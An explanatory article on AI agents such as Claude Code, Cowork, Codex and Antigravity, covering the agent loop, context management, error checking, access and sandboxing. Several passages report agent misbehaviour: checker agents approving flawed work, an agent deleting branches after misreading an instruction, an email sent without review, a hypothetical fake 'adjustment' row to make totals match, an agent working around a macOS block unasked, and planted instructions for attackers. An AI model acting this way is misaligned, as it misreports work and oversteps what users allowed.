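# Delegating work to AI agents: Claude Code, Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and Google Antigravity

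## What are these tools, and where did they come from?

Claude Code, Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and Google Antigravity are AI agents. In each, a language model works towards a goal a person has set, with access to files, a command line, a browser or a whole computer, and carries out many steps before it reports back. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and Cowork in January 2026. OpenAI released Codex in the spring of 2025 and made it the basis of ChatGPT Work in July 2026. Google released Antigravity in November 2025. All of them descend from tools for programmers, and since early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have offered much the same technology for office work.

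### The same request, to a chatbot and to an agent

One of the sample jobs in Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the post that launched the product, is turning a pile of screenshots of purchases into a spreadsheet of expenses. A person using a chatbot for this job finds the images, uploads them, asks for a table and copies it into a spreadsheet. If half the dates come out as plain text, she asks the chatbot how to fix them and follows its advice. She then saves the file where it belongs.

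If she uses an agent, she gives it access to the folder and describes the spreadsheet she wants. The agent opens the images, extracts the amounts and saves the spreadsheet next to the screenshots. She then compares a few rows with the originals.

The software reads the images and works out the table in both chat and agent use, but the agent also takes over the fetching, pasting, fixing and filing from the user. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, a tutorial from before the company merged the two, makes the same distinction: the chat user is "present for every turn" and gets text to read or copy, while the Cowork user describes the job once, checks back, and gets a finished file or a completed action.

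A chatbot and an agent can run on the same *model*, the trained program that takes in text and images and produces text. The model can produce a *tool call*, a structured request to do something outside the conversation, such as read a file, run a command or click a button, but it cannot carry out the request by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs tool calls, returns the results, manages the model's memory and enforces permissions. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal a person has set. A *chatbot* is a model that a person exchanges messages with, and the person carries out whatever follows from each reply.

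The model and the harness are separate, and a company can swap one without the other. At launch, Antigravity ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro but also supported Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI (Google, 2025). The two parts work better, though, when their makers fit them to each other. In *Codex is now generally available* (2025), OpenAI says it trained a model, GPT-5-Codex, specifically for the Codex harness, then adjusted the harness's instructions and tool definitions to suit such models.

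*Delegation* means handing over a task together with the authority to take the steps it needs, while remaining answerable for the outcome. It is easy to overlook that authority until an agent uses it. In July 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described asking both ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork to connect to his Gmail, help him prepare an MBA seminar, and answer any outstanding messages about it. About ten minutes later both had produced teaching materials and a reply to a colleague. Claude had left the reply as a draft, but ChatGPT had already sent it. Mollick attributed the surprise to his own settings, since he had earlier given ChatGPT permission to send email on his behalf, while Claude had instructions to ask first. A chatbot without access to his email could only have written a reply for him to paste.

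### Why programming came first

Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025 in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, which was mostly about the new model. The agent was a limited research preview that ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and submit the result to GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects. Anthropic reported that in early testing, Claude Code finished some tasks in a single pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes by hand.

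OpenAI has used the name Codex twice. The first Codex, from 2021, was a model that turned plain language into code. It powered the original GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). OpenAI retired the model in 2023, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex* reported. The present Codex is an agent. OpenAI released Codex CLI, a standalone program for the terminal, in April 2025 and a cloud version on 16 May, which is why its own posts give both months as the launch date. In the cloud version, each task ran for between one and 30 minutes on a copy of the user's project. The user could then turn the result into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody reviews before it joins the project.

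Programming suited this kind of tool partly because a computer can check much of the work. Programmers write tests, small programs that run the code and report whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that the company trained the model behind the cloud agent on real coding tasks using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, and that the model could keep running tests until they passed. Tests therefore help the agent during a task as well as the people who train it. But they only cover what somebody thought to test, and the same post told users that they still had to review all of the agent's code by hand.

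The other reason is that a programmer's work already consists of text and typed commands. A programmer can do everything on Anthropic's list of what Claude Code could do in February 2025 from a keyboard, without looking at a picture of the screen. A model that produces text can do the same with little translation. An accountant, by contrast, works in a spreadsheet program, an email client and perhaps a supplier's website with a login, and most of those are designed for a mouse.

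It probably also helped that the builders were programmers with their own work to hand over. Anthropic called Claude Code indispensable to its team while the tool was still a preview, and OpenAI's engineers were using Codex for renaming, restructuring code and writing tests.

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as Gemini 3 Pro. It had a code editor and a separate window for managing several agents. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *Google Antigravity* that it first looked like another adaptation of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, but that he found more in it on a closer look. In its launch post, Google argued that agents should have their own workspace rather than be "chatbots in a sidebar", and described agents that write a feature, start the application from the terminal and then test the feature in a browser.

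### From code to office work

Anthropic says Cowork grew out of the way developers used Claude Code, first for coding, as the company had expected, and soon for almost everything else. Cowork had the same foundations as Claude Code but a simpler screen with no terminal, where the user picked a folder and described a result. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first preview to 12 January 2026, for Max plan subscribers with a Mac. Access expanded to the cheaper Pro plan four days later and to Windows in February, and general release followed on 9 April.

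OpenAI reached office work by a similar route. On 2 February 2026, it released a desktop app for Codex that was meant to be easier to use than the earlier versions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) bases the company's ambitions beyond coding on the premise that "everything is controlled by code". An agent that writes good code can write a short script to rename 300 files, fill a workbook with formulas or pull figures from a project tracker, and the person who asked never has to see the script.

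Only half of the case for using agents in programming applies to office work. Scripts let agents do much of that work through typed commands, but people don't write test suites for documents such as client briefings. Anthropic's tutorial lists a step in which Cowork checks its own output for quality and accuracy. This is weaker than a test because the system checking for mistakes is the same one that may have made them. The person who asked for a memo or slide deck therefore has to do more of the checking than they would for code.

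On 7 July 2026 Anthropic began extending Cowork from the desktop to phones and the web, so that work no longer stopped when the user closed the laptop. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reported that more than 90 per cent of Cowork use was outside software development. On 9 July OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes as an agent with Codex technology built in. It gathers material from a user's connected apps, produces documents, spreadsheets and slides, and can work on a project for hours.

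Google has stayed closer to programmers. On 19 May, Google (2026) announced Antigravity 2.0, which turned the agent manager into an application that runs without a code editor. It also announced a command-line version and a kit for building custom agents. Google's introductory guide is for users of all levels, and its first exercises are fetching the news and scheduling reminders. Even so, Willison (2026), in *An opinionated guide to which AI to use to do stuff*, judged in late July that Google still had no established rival to Codex, ChatGPT Work and Cowork. He called Gemini Spark, a newer Google product, unproven.

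### The mergers and the present line-up

Chat and delegation began as separate products but now share the same apps. OpenAI predicted something similar when it launched the cloud version of Codex. It expected pairing, in which a programmer works alongside the tool in real time, to converge with delegating to a remote agent, which took longer and did not yet let the user correct the work midway. With the July 2026 release, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app that offers Chat, Work and Codex side by side.

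Anthropic went a step further on 16 September, when it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was merging the two products. Users of the merged version do not choose a mode, though Claude Code stayed separate. Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, quotes the company as saying that people used both products but disliked having to decide where a task belonged, and that what they had started in one did not carry over into the other. There are commercial motives too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, places the change within an industry-wide push towards a single "everything app", which keeps users inside one product for longer and makes it easier to sell expensive features as part of a subscription.

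The table shows the line-up in late 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* as of 24 November, OpenAI's February and July announcements, the 23 November version of the Google guide, and, for the retired Google tools, Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*.

| Product | Mainly for | Where a user finds it | Names retired or on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Programmers | Its own product, apart from the merged Claude | None |
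| Claude Cowork | Office work, on paid Claude plans | Desktop, web, phone and a Chrome side panel; increasingly inside any Claude conversation | The separate "Chat" and "Cowork" options in the message box |
| OpenAI Codex | Programmers and other technical users | A mode of the ChatGPT desktop app on every plan; also terminal, code editors and the web | The separate Codex app (July 2026) |
| ChatGPT Work | Office work | A mode of ChatGPT: on the desktop on every plan, on web and phone for paying users | The previous desktop app, now "ChatGPT Classic"; the Atlas browser, which OpenAI is withdrawing |
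| Google Antigravity | Programmers, with some reach beyond them | Standalone app, code editor, command line, developer kit, and extensions for other editors | Gemini CLI and the Gemini Code Assist extensions, for consumer accounts (18 June 2026) |

The range of products is still changing. In late November the merged Claude was still reaching individual subscribers gradually, and on company plans its availability depended on a setting. In October Anthropic also opened a preview of another app, Claude Duet, which it describes as a proactive agent.

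Mollick roughly separates the office products from the programmers' ones by what they show the user. Work and Cowork show the finished result, while Codex and Claude Code also show the files as they change, the commands and the tests. Product names are otherwise a poor guide, since "ChatGPT Work" covers two rather different tools. According to Willison, in the desktop app it is in effect a less intimidating interface to Codex, while on a phone it is essentially ChatGPT's existing tool for running code, now with internet access.

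Whether somebody is chatting or delegating therefore depends on how the software handles the task, and both can happen in the same window. A user who asks for advice on a budget gets a reply to act on, while one who asks for the budget to be reconciled may set off an hour of tool calls in her files. Users used to choose between the two by selecting a mode, but the merged Claude chooses for them based on the message. The difference in cost can be large. Nolan cites a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of coding tasks in which agentic work used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, as simple chat. Anthropic now advises, on its help page, that people who keep running into their usage limits tell Claude when they only need a quick answer.

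## How does an agent carry out a task that a chatbot would only answer?

An agent carries out a task by repeating a short cycle. The model specifies an action, the harness performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action based on that result.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the cycle works in OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic documents the equivalent for Claude Code. The two differ in detail, but this pseudocode fits both:

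```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + history + new request

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop

    for each tool call in reply:
        if permissions allow it:
            result = run the call
        else:
            result = "refused"
        add result to context

    if the limit on rounds or spending is reached:
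        stop
    if context is nearly full:
        replace older history with a summary
```

The user sees little of the prompt that first goes to the model. Bolin's sample request to Codex is seven words long and asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. Before adding those words, the harness puts in general instructions for the model, a description of each tool, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, any standing instructions and the name of the current folder. Each tool description covers what the tool does and which details the model should supply. For the tool that runs commands, those details include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

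The model then produces either a final message or one or more tool calls, sometimes with text. The harness runs any tool calls, adds their output to the end of the context and sends the whole context to the model again. It has to send everything because the model keeps no memory between requests.

That repetition is one reason agents use so many more tokens than chat. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call contains 50,000, and all 50 calls total about 1.3 million. Both companies reduce the computation with caching, which reuses earlier results for any opening stretch of text that has not changed. According to Bolin, Codex adds new information at the end where possible, even when a setting changes halfway through, because editing an earlier passage would make the system reprocess everything after it.

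Anthropic's documentation gives a small example of this loop. A programmer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file. In the first round, the agent runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it only sends a message reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

If a command fails, the error message is added to the model's context for the next round, just as a successful result would be. If the user or a permission rule refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as its result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

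### An invented example: 40 receipts

Suppose a consultant has a folder with 40 receipts from the past quarter, 31 PDFs and nine phone photos, and the statement for the company card she paid with. She gives an agent access to the folder and asks for an expense sheet listing the date, supplier, category and amount of each receipt. She also asks it to check the total against the card statement and leave the original files unchanged. The example is invented, but Anthropic introduced Cowork with a similar job involving screenshots.

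The first tool call lists the folder. The model then writes a short plan: read the PDFs, read the photos, build the sheet, compare the totals, report. Next it writes a script that extracts the text from all 31 PDFs, then opens the photos one at a time. The first eight open normally, but the ninth returns an error because the phone saved it in a format that the image tool doesn't support. The consultant ruled out changing the originals, so the agent makes a copy in another format, which opens. It shows a taxi receipt with a clear date and supplier but a faded amount. The agent finds the taxi firm's payment for that day on the card statement, enters £23.50 and adds a note to the row.

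The agent adds up the finished sheet and gets £1,954.20, but the statement total is £1,846.20. It compares the two line by line and finds a parking charge that is £120.00 in the sheet and £12.00 on the statement. It opens the parking receipt again, reads £12.00 this time, corrects the cell and repeats the sum, and the totals match. The model's next reply contains no tool call, only a message with the location of the sheet, the total and a request to look at the taxi row, and the agent stops.

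A chatbot user could get the same sheet, with the work divided differently:

| Stage | Agent | Person using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the material | Lists the folder | Finds the 40 files and uploads them, perhaps in batches |
| Planning | Writes a list of steps | Decides what to ask for, and in what order |
| Reading the receipts | Runs a script on the PDFs and opens the photos | Asks the chatbot for a table and checks that no receipt is missing |
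| The photo that won't open | Reads the error and converts a copy | Converts the photo, perhaps after asking how, and uploads it again |
| Building the sheet | Saves a spreadsheet in the folder | Copies the table into a spreadsheet and repairs the dates |
| Checking the total | Adds up the amounts, compares them with the statement and corrects the parking charge | Enters the sum, notices the £108 difference and looks for its cause |
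| Stopping | Sends a message once the totals match | Decides that the sheet is good enough |

Comparing the sheet with the statement can catch errors because the bank produced the statement independently of the agent. Adding up the agent's own column twice would have given £1,954.20 both times. The check is worthless for the taxi row, because the agent took that amount from the statement. It also doesn't cover the categories, which the agent inferred from the suppliers' names. The consultant can find this out only from the notes or by opening the sheet, whereas a chatbot user would have handled the faded receipt herself.

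### What makes the agent stop?

In an ordinary session, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The last message may therefore be a question, as Bolin points out, and even a confident report of success is only the model's judgement.

People and software can also stop the loop from outside. Developers who build on Claude Code can cap how many rounds an agent runs or how much money it spends. In the example with the failing tests, a cap of two rounds would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it changed anything. According to Anthropic, a user can also press Escape in Claude Code to cancel the running tool call, or type a correction while the agent works, which reaches the model as soon as the current calls finish.

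Claude Code and Codex both have a command, `/goal`, that sets a finishing condition in advance. In Claude Code, a second model checks the condition each time the first one tries to stop, and sends it back to work until it meets the condition or reaches a limit on rounds. Codex has had the command since release 0.128.0. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the agent must compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results or finished files, before it marks the goal complete. In one example, the goal is to bring a website's checkout delay below 120 milliseconds while its correctness tests still pass. An agent that cuts the delay from 180 to 135 milliseconds has to carry on, and so does one that gets below 120 by breaking a test. If the agent can't run the measurement, it has to report the obstacle, and running out of budget doesn't count as finishing either.

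This only works for conditions that somebody can check, such as "continue until the sheet matches the statement". An instruction like "continue until the categories are sensible" leaves the decision with the model again. A measurable condition also needs limits, because an agent could make the consultant's totals match by adding a row called "adjustment" for minus £108. OpenAI advises users to state the result they want, what must not change, and which files or tools the agent may use.

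### What keeps a long task on course?

The receipts would take an agent minutes, but tasks that last hours run into the limit of the *context window*, the amount of text and images the model can take into account at once. Every file the agent opens and every command it runs adds to the context, and Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Performance can suffer before the window is full. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the context grows. It affects all models to varying degrees. Anthropic attributes it partly to models relating every token to every other token, so twice as much text means about four times as many relationships. It also points out that models are trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Isabella He's *Context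 engineering* (2026) adds that keeping the context short saves users from paying to process material that no longer helps.

When the context gets close to the limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which the companies call *compaction*. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide, Claude Code had the model keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant tool output. The model then continued with the summary and the five files it had used most recently. Codex users once had to start compaction with a command, but by January 2026 it was automatic. Part of the Codex summary is encrypted, so users can't read all of it.

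Anthropic warns that summaries may omit detailed instructions from early in a conversation, so the consultant's request to leave the original files alone could be lost. The company recommends putting lasting rules in a standing instruction file, which the harness sends again with every request. Compaction can also fail if one file is so large that it fills the window again after each summary. In that case, Claude Code stops trying to summarize after a few attempts and shows an error.

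An agent can **keep notes in files** and read them back after its context is summarised or it starts afresh. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent playing Pokémon kept maps, lists of achievements and tallies over thousands of steps. One note recorded 1,234 steps of training on one route and eight levels gained towards a target of ten. After its context was cleared, the agent read its notes and carried on.

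Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, used four files to keep Codex working for about 25 hours on a design application, starting from an empty project. The files held the specification, a plan divided into milestones, the working instructions, and a record of progress and decisions. After each milestone, Codex ran its checks and had to repair any failure before moving on. The run used about 13 million tokens and produced roughly 30,000 lines of code. Choi, who published the account on OpenAI's developer site, judged the result real and testable but not perfect or ready for production. Because this was a single run with no comparison, it shows that such a long task is possible but not how much the four files contributed.

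**Plans and lists.** A written plan gives the model something to return to after a long detour. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan, and Claude Code has had a to-do list that marks each item as pending, in progress or completed. Among the office products, Anthropic says Cowork makes a plan and divides complex work into subtasks, and OpenAI says ChatGPT Work breaks projects into smaller steps. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends small steps partly because they are easier for Codex to test and for the user to review.

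**Tests as feedback.** An agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong and often where to look. OpenAI's guide advises users to include ways to reproduce a problem and check the fix, because Codex produces better work when it can verify it. Anthropic advises making the checks in a loop as quantitative as possible. Its sample instructions for changing a web page have the agent open the page in a browser, click the new button, compare screenshots from before and after, and look for new errors. If any step fails, the agent must fix the problem and rerun all the checks. In the receipts task, the agent checks its work against the card statement instead of tests.

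**Questions back to the user.** The files don't always contain everything the agent needs, so it may have to ask the user. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex asks follow-up questions in its plan mode, where it proposes an approach before it changes anything. Users of ChatGPT Work can answer questions and change direction while the agent works. The agent may have to wait for an answer, which matters more if the consultant has started the job and gone to lunch. Asking everything at the start avoids most of the waiting, but some questions, such as the one about the faded taxi receipt, only come up once the agent has opened the files.

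The need for these aids changes as models improve. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running work reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summaries did not fully fix this, so engineers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so they removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions built into a harness go out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic had deleted more than 80 per cent of Claude Code's general instructions for its newest models without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Advice on managing an agent's context is therefore worth checking against the current model.

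### Why catching errors matters so much

A long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes. Suppose the receipts task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent. If the agent also catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a correct final result rises to about 95 per cent.

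More generally, if each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance that *n* steps leave no error is

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

With *p* at 99 per cent, the benefit of repair grows quickly with the length of the task:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

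In this formula, repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as raising each step's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore still finish a long job, and a good check may help more than a slightly better model.

The inputs are illustrative, and 99 per cent is probably too low for some tasks. Mollick described in One Useful Thing how Codex spent 30 minutes checking his book manuscript and followed up 195 references. At 99 per cent per reference, with no repairs, Codex would have only a 14 per cent chance of checking them all without a mistake. Mollick found no errors in its notes, although he found many of them nitpicky. It was one run, and he would have noticed a false complaint more easily than a faulty reference that Codex had missed.

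The formula also treats the steps as independent, which they rarely are. An agent that confuses the day and the month on one of a supplier's receipts will probably do so on all of them. When errors cluster, more runs come out perfect than the formula predicts, but the bad ones contain many mistakes. The formula also counts any remaining error as a failure, however small. The consultant might not mind a train ticket under "meals", but she would mind an extra zero on the parking charge.

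The nine-in-ten repair rate is the most doubtful of the assumptions. Anthropic's post on long-running work reports that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it even when a person would find it mediocre, especially in design, which has no pass-or-fail test. The post also describes using a separate agent as the checker. In early runs, this agent found genuine faults but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Making it reliable took several rounds of adjusting its instructions, though this was still easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

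The same engineer gave a one-sentence request for a retro game maker to a single agent and to a system with separate agents for planning, building and checking. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The larger system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game the engineer could play, though it had some awkward physics and a wall too high to jump. This is one comparison, judged by the person who built the system, and the planning agent also expanded the request, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checking agent alone. With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the checking agent was no longer worth its cost on tasks the building agent could already do well alone, but it still helped on harder ones.

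To repair a mistake, the agent must also be able to undo what it has done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. It can't do the same for a change to a remote database, and no harness can recall an email like the one ChatGPT sent to Mollick's colleague. Errors in such actions have to be caught before the agent acts, which is one purpose of permission checks.

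The calculation fails most seriously when the agent has misunderstood the goal. Suppose the consultant wanted to bill one client, and only 28 of the 40 receipts belonged to that client's project. The agent reads every receipt correctly, repairs the parking charge and matches the statement to the penny, but the sheet is useless for her purpose. Its checks couldn't reveal the mistake because they all tested the sheet against the agent's own interpretation of the request. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of misunderstanding the goal, the 95 per cent falls to about 86 per cent, and even perfect checking of the steps can't raise it above 90.

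Such misreadings do happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared code project. Errors in a plan also carry over into all the work that follows, so the engineer behind the game maker told the planning agent to specify what the application should do and leave the technical details until later.

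The user has to supply what the agent's own reading of the task misses. Choi wrote the specification file to keep Codex from building "something impressive but wrong", and listed in it both what the project should include and what it should leave out. Plan mode lets the user correct the approach before the work begins. In the consultant's case, the agent could have prevented the mistake by asking whether all 40 receipts belonged on the sheet. She could also have prevented it by naming the client in her request.

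## What can the agent reach, and where does it run?

The consultant in the receipts example gave her agent one folder. The agent could build the sheet from it, but couldn't search her email for the taxi firm's own receipt or submit the claim to her client. An agent can act only through the tools in its harness, and only on the files and accounts those tools can open. That access may cover a few uploaded copies or everything on the user's screen.

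### From uploaded files to the whole screen

Uploading files gives the agent the narrowest kind of access. The agent works on copies, so it can't damage the originals, and it sees only what the user chose. This suits a job that needs a few known files and produces a result to download. The contents still go to the company that runs the model. If the user forgot a file, the agent can't fetch it.

An agent with access to a folder can look for the files it needs and save its results there. This helps most when nobody knows in advance which of 300 documents matter, but the agent may also overwrite or delete files the user wanted to keep. Cowork can open only the folders that the user has connected, while Codex by default can read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the folder where it is running, according to OpenAI. The wider read access helps programmers because a bug may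 come from a library stored elsewhere on the disk, but it can also expose private files in other folders, such as tax returns.

A command line lets the agent run programs, including ones it has just written. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in his web application, asking it to look for the cause, and leaving his computer. When he came back, the agent was opening browser windows, although he had not told it to use a browser. It had written test pages, opened them in Firefox and Safari, and used the Mac's own screenshot command to look at them. When macOS blocked one method of identifying the windows, it found another. To open the faulty dialog box, it edited the application's pages to simulate a keypress.

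The eventual fix was two lines long. Willison concluded that a coding agent can do anything a person can do by typing commands into a terminal, so giving it a command line grants much broader access than people might expect. An attacker could exploit the same resourcefulness by planting instructions for the agent to follow.

Connectors link the agent to services such as Gmail, Slack or Google Drive. The model can request every message from one supplier since 1 July, for example, and the service returns them as structured text. A connector, where one exists, is usually the quickest and most reliable way to use a service. It also lets the agent act in the user's name, and a sent email or a cancelled meeting affects other people immediately. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a connector call marked as destructive. The connector supplies that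 mark, so the protection depends on its developer having labelled the call correctly.

An agent can use its own browser for the many websites that have no connector. Anthropic added one to the Cowork desktop app on 26 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* lists filling in a form, copying numbers from a dashboard and working through a portal as examples. The browser starts out separate from the user's own tabs and logins, but the user can import logins or sign in to sites while using it. Anthropic warns that Claude can use those sign-ins in later sessions on the same computer. A login supplied for one task may therefore still work months later for an unrelated one.

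The agent can also work in the user's everyday browser. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the Claude in Chrome extension can read the current page, click, type and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. She doesn't have to sign in to her work systems again, and websites treat the agent's actions as her own.

*Computer use* lets an agent operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can reach desktop programs that have neither a connector nor a web version. Anthropic added it to Cowork and Claude Code on 23 March 2026. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that Codex can operate Mac apps even while the screen is locked. The user must first grant Codex the system permissions to record the screen and control other apps.

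When Claude uses a computer through Cowork, it works from screenshots, which may include an open private message. It asks before first using each application, and by default it can't open trading or cryptocurrency apps. But Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications. Actions in an approved app can also affect one the user never approved. For example, a link Claude clicks in an email program may open in Chrome. Anthropic advises against letting Claude use banking, healthcare or government apps this way.

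### Why is operating the screen slow and fragile?

Computer use is the agent loop with pictures in it:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
2. The model finds the relevant part of the picture and requests an action, such as a click at a certain point or some typing.
3. The harness performs the action.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model works out what changed and what to do next.

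Suppose the agent has to enter 40 receipts through the screen of an old expenses portal that the consultant's client uses, and each receipt takes eight clicks or entries. At five seconds per action, the 320 actions take almost 27 minutes, while a connector might send all 40 rows in one call. Anthropic gives a similar comparison for Slack, where a connector fetches messages in seconds and working through the screen takes much longer.

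The screen may also change between the screenshot and the click. If a notification appears, or the page finishes loading and pushes the "Save" button down, the click may land on something else. The agent may misread a small figure or miss a field that is only visible after scrolling. A failed connector call normally returns an error message the model can read, but a missed click may leave the screen looking much the same.

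Harnesses can save time by batching, in which the model requests several actions at once, but the agent then can't adjust its plan between those actions.

Cowork tries a connector first, then a browser, and the screen last. OpenAI's *Computer Use* likewise recommends using a dedicated plugin where one exists and the screen only for tasks that require visual inspection, such as reproducing a fault in an app's sign-up process. The user can therefore speed up a job considerably by connecting a service before the agent starts.

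### How well do agents operate a computer?

Agents use computers well on short tasks. OSWorld-Verified is an established test of computer use, and most of its tasks take a person a couple of minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that, as of 1 August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0 per cent of them and the best system completed 90.2 per cent.

Longer work is harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong introduced in June, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, which is close to the consultant's problem, the agent has to submit a reimbursement claim through an old portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through email and a bank account. During the task, a new email changes what the claim requires. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the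 user can settle, and a simulated user will answer if the agent asks.

Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5 per cent on the older test, completed only 20.6 per cent of these tasks. On 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, with 44.3 per cent. Another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting scored 31.4 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark's August release also changed some tasks and their grading, as Steel.dev points out, and companies often report results under their own settings.

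The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were not yet on that leaderboard. They led Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a different test made up of long professional tasks, passing 47.5 and 46.9 per cent of them respectively.

Published scores often look higher than completion rates because they give partial credit. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and a task counts as complete only if all of its checkpoints pass. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, which was 77.7 per cent for the leading Opus 5 run. If failures were spread randomly over the checkpoints, that run would have completed roughly one task in a thousand. It completed more than four in ten, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

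Clicking is now a minor problem for agents. In the original OSWorld 2.0 experiments, they handled individual steps well but lost track of the user's conditions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. Long tasks depend on agents finding and fixing their own mistakes, but these agents spent under 7 per cent of their effort on this.

Speed has improved as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model earned a partial score of 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI simulated the delays and used only the tasks that work without internet access. Even so, an agent working through the screen may be faster than a person doing the same, though it is slower than one using a connector.

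### On the user's machine, in a virtual machine or in the cloud

In both Codex and Cowork, the model runs on the company's servers. Where the harness carries out the tool calls varies, and there are three main possibilities.

If the calls run directly on the user's machine, the agent can use her files, programs and settings, and it starts with her permissions. A *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can touch, can narrow those permissions. Codex's default sandbox limits where commands can write and blocks their internet access. Commands can still read widely, but blocking the network makes this less dangerous, because a command that reads a file of passwords can't then post them to a website. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes a stricter, read-only profile and one called "danger-full-access" that removes the local sandbox restrictions.

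A virtual machine is a software imitation of a separate computer, with its own operating system. An agent working inside one can install programs and run code without affecting the real computer, except for any files the user shares with it. However, the virtual machine uses the real computer's disk space, memory and battery, and it stops when that computer does.

When an agent runs in the cloud, the company supplies a separate computer for it. The job continues after the user shuts her laptop, and a faulty script can't harm her disk. The agent can reach her files only if she uploads them or leaves a connection to her machine open.

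Any sandbox restricts only what runs inside it, so it doesn't restrict emails the agent sends through a connector or clicks it makes in the user's real applications through computer use.

### Why Cowork moved to the cloud

Cowork originally used a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, commands and any code Claude wrote ran in the virtual machine, while Claude's file tools ran directly on the computer and checked each request against the list of connected folders. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic said the company added the virtual machine, which contained only data the user had explicitly added to the session, for "capability, safety, and security reasons".

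Rieseberg gave the reasons for abandoning this design in early October 2026, in a post reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). He wrote that people liked what Claude could do but disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and performance. They also disliked that work stopped when they closed the laptop, and they wanted to use Cowork from a phone.

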